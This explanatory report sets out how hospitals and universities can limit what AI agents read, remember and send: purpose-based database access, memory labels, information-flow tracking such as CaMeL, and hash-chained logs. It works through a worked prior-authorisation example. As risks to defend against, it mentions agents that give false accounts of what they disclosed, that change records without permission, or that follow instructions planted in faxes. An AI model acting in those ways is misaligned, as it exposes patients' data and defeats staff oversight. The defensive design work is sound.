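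This kind of filter is meant to infer what a task needs from ordinary language, but it can make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that models often kept more detail than the answer required. An overly strict filter could also remove the one result the doctor needed, and the second model could not detect the omission.

The filter also raises a legal problem, because it has to read the data to choose from it, and under HIPAA that reading is itself a use. If a supplier hosts the filter, the whole record leaves the hospital before the filter removes anything. A hospital should therefore run the filter on its own machines and use fixed rules to narrow the data before the filter reads it. For the nurse's request, those rules could pass along only a year of diabetes-related tests and leave out the psychiatric notes.

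### Matching data to a purpose

None of these controls checks why the agent is requesting the data. *Hippocratic Databases* (2002), by Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues at IBM, proposed that a database record the permitted purposes for each column, along with who may use the column for each purpose, which outsiders may receive the data and how long to keep them. Each query would include a purpose, and the database would return only what the policy allowed. The design also included a check for queries that look unusual for their purpose. This would suit agents well, because it could flag a query that returns 3,000 patients when its purpose is to send a message to one family doctor.

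Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li developed the matching rule in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (2008). They arranged purposes in a tree, with general ones at the top. Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes, *A*, and a set of prohibited ones, *P*. A request with purpose *p* succeeds only if

*p* ∈ *A*↓ and *p* ∉ *P*↕.

*A*↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. *P*↕ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them.

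Suppose a hospital puts "updating another doctor" and "scheduling" under "care", with "payment" on a separate branch. It labels blood sugar results as allowed for care and prohibited for scheduling. The rule then gives these answers:

- "Updating another doctor" succeeds, because it is below "care" and isn't above or below "scheduling".
- "Scheduling" fails, because it is prohibited.
- "Payment" fails, because it isn't below "care".
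- "Care" also fails, because it is above "scheduling", so a request for care in general might include scheduling.

The last answer is especially useful for agents because if a developer tries to avoid errors by giving an agent the vaguest available purpose, the database will deny the agent access to any data prohibited for a narrower purpose on that branch.

In *Limiting Disclosure in Hippocratic Databases* (2004), Kristen LeFevre and colleagues found that enforcing such policies took little extra computing time, even for individual cells of a table. Labelling the data takes more work, since someone has to decide the permitted purposes for thousands of columns. Free text is also hard to label because a single note may serve several purposes.

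In Byun and Li's model, the user states a purpose and the system checks whether the user's role permits it. An agent shouldn't state its own purpose, for the same reasons that declared purposes are unreliable on exchange networks. The hospital's software could instead set the purpose from the button the nurse clicked or the work queue the task came from. If the nurse types a free-form request, an AI model may have to classify its purpose and could get it wrong, but the role check would still limit the agent to purposes permitted for a nurse. This approach is an inference from the older work, which was designed for human users.

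Once the results leave the database, the rule no longer controls them. The agent could save them to its memory or put them in the wrong message.

### Checking a memory before the agent recalls it

For some tasks, the simplest solution is to keep no memory. In one of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, a travel planner normally saves the user's trip and consults past conversations. When the user's privacy preference was on, the tool server blocked both actions, and the user received the same itinerary. This is a single demonstration, and a referral that takes three weeks needs some memory.

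Where the agent keeps a memory, the software can attach a label to each item and check it before putting the item in the context window. Liu tested this for one kind of label, the audience. When the software saves a fact, it records who was present in the conversation. It later recalls the fact only if everyone now present was in that group:

*V* ⊆ *Aud*(*m*)

Here *V* is the set of people who can see the current conversation, and *Aud*(*m*) is the recorded audience of memory *m*. A memory from a doctor's private conversation therefore can't be recalled in a team meeting, but a memory from the meeting is still available when the doctor is alone with the agent. If the software can't determine who is present, it recalls only public information.

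Across 79 invented scenarios, the software found every permitted fact and let no forbidden one into the context window. It also applied the fallback correctly in all 16 scenarios where evidence about who was present was missing, inconsistent or otherwise too uncertain. As Liu acknowledges, the absence of leaks follows from the rule's design and doesn't measure how well the rule resists real attacks. The test does show that the rule can be applied consistently to several types of memory store. A direct search also returns "not found" whether a fact is missing or forbidden, which matters in a hospital because "you may not see the HIV result" reveals that a result exists.

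The rule sometimes blocks too much. If a nurse and a doctor each told the agent about a patient's allergy in separate conversations, the agent couldn't mention either memory when talking to both of them, though in a hospital the allergy should be in the chart anyway. The software also withholds some merged summaries from everyone but the agent's owner. Liu didn't test how much the checks slow the agent down.

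An audience label wouldn't have protected the woman who takes lithium if the doctor who wrote her referral had also asked the agent to book her hearing test. The same doctor was present both times, so the agent could recall the lithium. A hospital could add Byun and Li's test and an expiry time, so that the agent recalls a memory only if

*V* ⊆ *Aud*(*m*), and *p* matches the purposes of *m*, and now < expiry(*m*).

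The hearing test would then fail the purpose check, and the note would disappear after the referral. The hospital should also label each memory with its source, so that it can correct or delete the memory when the chart changes. This combination is an inference, and it depends on accurate labels. A model that saves "takes lithium" under "general care" would defeat the purpose check, so the software should copy the labels from the task instead of letting the model choose them.

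### Tracking where the data may go

The agent now has the two results and is about to send a message. Information-flow tracking checks whether this recipient may have this information. The software gives each value a set of permitted recipients, *R*. If the agent combines two values, the result may go only to recipients permitted for both:

*R*(combined) = *R*(first) ∩ *R*(second)

Suppose the nurse and the family doctor may receive the blood results, and the nurse and a psychiatrist may receive a therapy summary. If the agent wrote a message based on both, the software would let the agent send it only to the nurse.

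An ordinary agent mixes everything in its context window, so once the model has read two documents, software can't determine which one influenced a sentence and has to treat both as sources. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this problem by dividing the work. One model writes a short program from the user's request without seeing any retrieved data. Another extracts values from documents but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence.

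A loss of seven percentage points is reasonable in exchange for a guarantee about where data can go, though a hospital would need to measure the loss on its own tasks. A program written in advance is poorly suited to work in which each step depends on what the agent just read.

Another limitation, which Sharma and colleagues point out, is that CaMeL and the similar system FIDES apply policies written in advance. These policies don't establish what the user asked for today. In their example, a $500 spending limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100. Likewise, a policy that lets family doctors receive laboratory results would allow the agent to send every result when the nurse asked for two. Flow tracking limits who receives data, so it works best with controls that limit what data the agent gets. It may also miss the kind of disclosure through choices that *AgentTell*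 measured.

### What a useful log records

The remaining control is a log of the agent's actions. Booth and colleagues say that one focus of NIST's planned project is linking an agent's actions to its own identity, and they ask how to make logs tamper-proof. They don't propose a log format, but a useful log for the nurse's request could contain the following.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
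| Task and purpose | Task 4817, updating another doctor |
| Person and agent | Nurse 212, messaging agent 3 |
| Credential | Laboratory results for one patient, valid for five minutes |
| Tool call and decision | Search for two blood sugar tests, allowed under policy version 8 |
| Fields returned | Test name, value, date |
| Recipients of data | The model's host, the family doctor's practice |

The log should contain field names but not field values, or it becomes a second copy of the chart. It still identifies patients and staff, so it needs its own access limits and deletion date. Kochar and colleagues would keep records of an agent's actions only as far as the task requires, unless the law requires more. That exception is important for regulated records because HIPAA requires audit controls.

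The record system and tool server should write the log, not the agent, since an agent can give a false account of what it disclosed. To make later changes visible, the software can include in each entry a hash, which is a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone alters an old entry in a hash chain, its hash and every later one no longer match. The hospital should store recent hashes somewhere else, because an administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all its hashes. The chain also can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

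A hospital's log may be only one of several records of what an agent did. In another of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, an agent queried eight publishers about a phone. Publishers that honoured the user's privacy preference stopped logging the queries, but the AI provider's log of which publishers the agent had called and what it had asked them stayed almost the same. A hospital that runs an agent on its own machines can inspect what remains after a task, but if a supplier hosts the agent, the hospital has to rely on the supplier's word or negotiate a right to check.

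Each entry includes the purpose and the fields returned, so software can compare those fields with the list the hospital approved for that purpose and send only the mismatches to a reviewer. If the nurse's agent had also fetched the patient's address, that field alone would flag the task. The comparison can't catch a mistake in the approved list, so a reviewer should also check a random sample of the tasks that matched.

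## How could an institution scope an agent, step by step?

Suppose a US hospital wants an agent to prepare prior-authorisation requests, which ask an insurer to agree in advance to pay for a test or treatment. HIPAA counts this work as payment, so the minimum necessary standard applies to what the agent reads. It also applies to what the insurer receives, except for fields the standard electronic form requires. The hospital has to turn the minimum necessary standard into settings that software can enforce.

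### The purpose in one sentence

The hospital could define the purpose as follows: "The agent prepares the request that a patient's insurer requires before it will pay for one service that a clinician here has ordered. Staff check the request and send it."

The later decisions depend on this wording. The agent doesn't need permission to send anything, since staff do that. It has no reason to search a chart for other services to bill, because the purpose covers one service that a clinician has already ordered. The relevant data are those the insurer requires, not everything that might persuade it, and appealing a refusal is a separate task.

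HIPAA doesn't require such a sentence, but the hospital can't work out what is necessary for a purpose it hasn't defined.

### Patients, entries and dates

A clinician orders a lower-back MRI for a woman with back pain. Her insurer asks for recent examination findings, evidence of at least six weeks of treatment with exercise or medicine, and the result of any earlier back scan.

The agent needs only the chart of the patient named in the order. The hospital's software can give it an order number from the work queue but no tool for searching by name, so it can't open anyone else's chart.

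To choose the entries, staff can list what would show that each of the insurer's criteria is met. This request needs the woman's identity and insurance details, the order, notes from three visits about her back, a physiotherapist's summary, an X-ray report and two prescriptions for painkillers. None of the criteria depends on her laboratory results, her messages to the hospital or her treatment for depression.

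The criteria also help set the dates. Six months of notes and prescriptions would cover six weeks of treatment, even if she then waited for an appointment. Earlier scans stay relevant longer, so the hospital might allow three years for those. It should check both periods against past requests.

The counts below are for an illustrative case in which the woman's record has 500 entries, her clinic has 2,000 patients with records of the same size, and the clinic's authorisation clerks have a role that lets them open four types of entry.

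| Entries the agent can reach | Clinician's login | Clerk's role | Task-based scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, contact and insurance details | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Orders | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Visit and therapy notes | 110 | 110 | 4 |
| Imaging reports | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| Prescriptions | 80 | 0 | 2 |
| Laboratory results | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| Messages and other entries | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for this patient | 500 | 180 | 10 |
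| Total for all patients within reach | 1,000,000 | 360,000 | 10 |

For this patient, the clerk's role gives the agent access to 172 entries that the request doesn't need, but to neither of the two prescriptions that it does need. This happens because a role has to cover every request a clerk handles, whereas a task-based scope can be fitted to a single request. The table shows what the agent could open, which may be much more than it would actually open.

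A list of entries for each type of request would serve as the standard protocol that HIPAA allows for routine disclosures. The Network for Public Health Law's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* reports HHS advice that organisations exchanging electronic records can automate the minimum necessary standard for these disclosures. It gives the example of disease reporting, where codes in a patient's record trigger a report with a fixed set of data, and software checks local rules before sending it. An order for a scan could trigger a list of entries in the same way.

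HIPAA requires only reasonable efforts, so the hospital needn't prove that nine entries would have been too few. But insurers' criteria differ, and writing the lists takes time. The hospital could start with the services it requests most often and leave the rest to staff.

A list of entries doesn't fully deal with free text. One of the visit notes might mention that the woman has slept badly since her divorce. The agent has to read that note to get the examination findings, but its draft can quote them without attaching the note.

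### What the agent may do, and who approves it

The agent may read the listed entries and write a draft to the work queue. It can't send the draft, change the chart, search the web or call another agent. The *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry coalition, gives the example of a prior-authorisation agent that changes formulary records (lists of approved medicines) without permission. An agent without write access to those records can't change them, even if it misinterprets its task.

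Published advice disagrees about whether a human must approve the request itself. The council says organisations should at least require human approval for billing submissions and for access to records beyond the immediate clinical context. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, makes approval optional for low-risk prior authorisations and relies on periodic review. Yet the chapter points out that an error by such an agent reaches an outside system before anyone looks at it.

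Staff should send every request themselves, at least at first, because the hospital can't take back what an insurer has read. The AEPD describes a security rule of thumb, the Rule of 2, under which an agent shouldn't combine all three of uncontrolled input, access to sensitive data and automatic action without human supervision. A prior-authorisation agent reads health data and may read faxes from other clinics, which could contain planted instructions, so a person should control the sending.

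The main argument for automatic sending is volume. The handbook chapter cites a federal rule as a primary reason hospitals automate. The rule requires insurers to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days. Those deadlines apply to insurers, so they don't require a hospital to send anything unchecked.

Approval is worth little if nobody reads the draft. As the chapter notes, a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations without incident will review the next one less carefully. The screen could show each criterion next to the entry that supports it and highlight any entry that supports none of them. The hospital should also track how often staff change or reject drafts, since a rate near zero may mean that they are approving drafts without reading them. It could test for this by occasionally giving staff a practice draft with an unneeded entry.

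### What it may remember, and what the hospital reviews

The council warns of "unauthorized persistence", in which an agent keeps patient data and uses it in later, unrelated sessions. It recommends agents that keep nothing between sessions. Such an agent can still handle a request that waits a week for an answer if the work queue holds the request's status: the order number, the insurer, the date sent and anything missing. When the insurer replies, the software starts a new session with that status, and the agent reads the current entries again if it needs them.

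Only the staff handling this request, and the agent when it resumes the request, may use the status. The software deletes it once staff have filed the insurer's decision. The hospital keeps the request itself with its billing records, under the same retention rules. The agent may keep a tip such as "this insurer rejects requests without physiotherapy dates" for later requests, once a staff member has checked that it identifies no patient.

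The record system logs each entry it returns, and software compares the log with the approved list. The council recommends a quarterly access review for agents that handle limited PHI. For those closer to clinical care, it adds real-time monitoring for unusual behaviour and a yearly simulated attack. This agent reads clinical notes, so the stricter checks seem appropriate.

The handbook chapter suggests that a prior-authorisation agent might pause automatically if an insurer's approval rate moves far from its usual level. That could catch bad requests but not those containing too much data, because sending extra data may well lead to more approvals. The hospital should also pause the agent after a sudden rise in attempts to open entries outside the list.

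In the next table, "duty" means HIPAA requires the step, even if the hospital chooses the details. "Advice" means a regulator recommends it. "Judgement" covers everything else, including recommendations from industry bodies.

| Decision | Setting for this agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One request for one ordered service | Judgement |
| Patients | The patient in the order | Duty to limit access; the one-patient rule is judgement |
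| Entries | The ten on the list for this scan and insurer | Duty to limit what the agent reads and sends; automating the list follows HHS advice; its contents are judgement |
| Dates | Six months, or three years for scans | Judgement |
| Actions | Read the listed entries and write a draft | Duty to restrict software's access; the exact actions are judgement |
| Routine approval | Staff check and send every request | Judgement |
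| Unusual requests | Staff review each disclosure individually | Duty |
| Memory | Status in the work queue until staff file the decision; tips without patient data | Judgement |
| Log | Agent, responsible person, order, entries returned and recipient | Duty to record and review activity; the detail is judgement |
| Risk analysis | Amount and type of data, and who receives it | Duty to analyse risks; covering AI tools this way is HHS advice |
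| Supplier | Business associate agreement that repeats this scope | Duty to have the agreement; repeating the scope is judgement |

### When the scope doesn't fit

Suppose the insurer replies by asking for all of the woman's records from the past two years. The agent can't widen its own access, so it passes the request to a member of staff, who reviews it individually. The reviewer might ask the insurer which criterion is still unproven, then approve access to one more note for this request only, expiring the same day. If this insurer keeps asking for the same note, the hospital should consider adding it to the list.

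The scope will sometimes block a record the agent needs. Perhaps the woman went to the emergency department after a fall, and the doctor filed a note about her leg weakness under "fall" rather than "back pain". Without that note, the insurer might refuse an urgent scan. A staff member should be able to open the chart under their own login, attach the note and send the request at once. The staff member then reports the error so the hospital can correct the list.

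Later, the finance department may want the agent to write appeals, or to study which wording gets requests approved. Both go beyond the original purpose. Appeals could have their own list and dates. The study would draw on many patients' records, so the hospital should ask whether totals without names would be enough. The hospital has to check either new use against HIPAA and the supplier's contract before changing any settings.

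The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026), which covers a hospital system and a university, says material changes to an AI feature's intended use, data sources or autonomy "may require" additional review. Making that review mandatory would be safer for an agent that reads PHI.

After any such change, or a new version of the model, the hospital can rerun what the AEPD calls golden tests, a fixed set of cases with known correct results. Some cases should include entries that look relevant but aren't, and others should include an unusual entry that a narrow list might miss.

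When the hospital retires the agent, it should first hand unfinished requests to staff, or patients could wait for scans that nobody is pursuing. It then revokes the agent's credentials, tests that they no longer work, and cancels any scheduled jobs. The hospital should also get written confirmation that the supplier has returned or destroyed the PHI, including any in logs and backups, as their contract requires. HIPAA requires the hospital to keep its written policies for six years after they were last in effect.

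### The university version

A university could use the same procedure for an agent that helps an adviser prepare for a meeting. The purpose might be "to list the courses that one student still needs to graduate, so that the adviser can check them".

The agent can open a student's record only if the student has an appointment with that adviser. This rule is a judgement call, but it helps the university meet its duty to check for a legitimate educational interest. The agent cannot open disability or disciplinary files. Removing the date of birth from a transcript is also a judgement call. This case needs no date limit, because first-year courses count towards the degree too.

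The supplier has to qualify as a school official. The University of Maine System's *Policies & Guidelines* show one way to combine a contract with limits on data fields. They allow student records in one managed ChatGPT workspace, except Social Security, driver's licence and state identification numbers. This permission doesn't cover personal accounts.

The rules on memory become stricter here. *Agentic AI Guidelines*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, says that agents that retain chat history shouldn't have access to FERPA data, because retained copies undermine the source system's ability to remove data. Wharton notes that the ban depends on whether the university needs to be able to delete people's data on request. In this example, the adviser would put anything worth keeping in the student's advising record, where the student can inspect it. The contract should also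 require an access log, although FERPA doesn't.

### The GDPR version

Suppose a private hospital in Dublin uses the prior-authorisation agent for requests to private insurers. The ten entries could stay the same, but every stored copy needs a deletion date. The GDPR's medical-care exception for health data may not cover sending that data to an insurer, so the hospital should settle that question before it builds anything.

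The hospital almost certainly has to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it uses. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk, and gives large-scale use of health data as an example. The AEPD says that using an agent doesn't always trigger this duty, because it depends on the processing and the type of agent. The AEPD also says that if the hospital has already assessed its prior authorisations, the hospital should review that assessment.

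Article 35 requires the assessment to contain at least four things. For this agent, the hospital could write the following:

- Description: the purpose, each tool call, the entries it returns and every company that receives them. The hospital should also state how independent the agent is. The AEPD's scale runs from an agent that proposes while a person acts to one that acts while a person watches.
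- Necessity and proportionality: a reason for each of the ten entries, and an explanation of why an ordinary form that copies fields, without a language model, wouldn't do.
- Risks to patients: an insurer learns of a patient's depression, a missing note delays a scan, the draft misstates earlier treatment, or a planted instruction in a fax redirects the agent.
- Measures: the control for each risk, the test results that support it and the risk that remains.

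The assessment must cover harm to patients, so a list of possible fines and bad publicity wouldn't be enough. The hospital must seek advice from its data protection officer. If a high risk remains that it can't reduce, it must consult the regulator before using the agent. It must also review the assessment when the risks change, for example when the agent gets a new tool.

The hospital also needs a processor contract with the supplier. By law, this must state the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of data and the kinds of people concerned. It must also cover confidentiality, security, the supplier's use of other processors, help with patients' rights requests, audits, and deletion or return of the data when the service ends. The hospital could attach its scope table as its written instructions. In our judgement, the contract should also require the supplier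 to give notice before changing the model, so that the hospital knows when to rerun its tests.

### How published procedures compare

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance explicitly covers prior-authorisation tools. It tells hospitals to apply the minimum necessary standard, sign business associate agreements and consider reserving the right to audit suppliers. It also tells them to monitor tools more often the closer the tools are to decisions about care. This fits the procedure above, but the guidance is high-level and doesn't show how to choose the entries or dates for a task. Its sections on privacy and data security don't mention agent memory. The two organisations planned more practical playbooks and a voluntary certification based on them.

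The industry council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) starts with justifying the use, then covers supplier vetting, the contract and installation. This order is sensible because a hospital that signs the contract first may define the purpose to suit the product. The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) accompanies a form that each hospital adapts, with checkboxes and blanks for allowed and prohibited uses. US and international security agencies have also published steps for deploying agents safely, according to the Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Agencies Warn of Agentic AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026).

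Institutions differ in who can stop a deployment. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes how a 25-member committee at CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, dropped the supplier of an AI note-taker that couldn't meet its requirements on patient data. At Nebraska, the coordinating bodies advise but don't approve individual systems on their own. An oversight committee reviews problems, and operational leaders can suspend a system.

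University policies broadly agree on narrow access, logging and human approval of important actions. The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* forbids agentic features without explicit approval. The universities disagree more about whether agents should use a person's login. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) treats an agent's actions as those of the person or system account that authorised it, and asks users to limit the agent's access and revoke it after the task. Wharton proposes banning agents from a person's login session and says user-level controls can't adequately protect student records. Wharton's position is more convincing, because an adviser can't easily tell what her login lets an agent open. Wharton also recommends matching logs across systems, since a request that appears in the student database's log but not in any approved agent's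 log may have come from an unapproved agent.

Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* advises people to disable or limit agent memory and to keep sensitive data out of agents' notes. The industry council and Wharton also prefer agents that keep nothing. For organisations that need agent memory, the AEPD gives the most detail on managing it, including letting unused entries expire and deleting unneeded login details. The Nebraska and Vermont policies have no rule on agent memory.

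No published study appears to have tested whether any of these procedures makes agents read less or better protects patients or students. CommonSpirit's decision shows that a committee can reject a supplier, but it didn't test a scope. A hospital could rerun old requests under both the clerk's role and the task-based scope, and compare how many unneeded entries the agent opens, how much evidence it misses and how much staff time each scope takes. Insurers' decisions on new requests would help show whether the narrower scope delays anyone's care.
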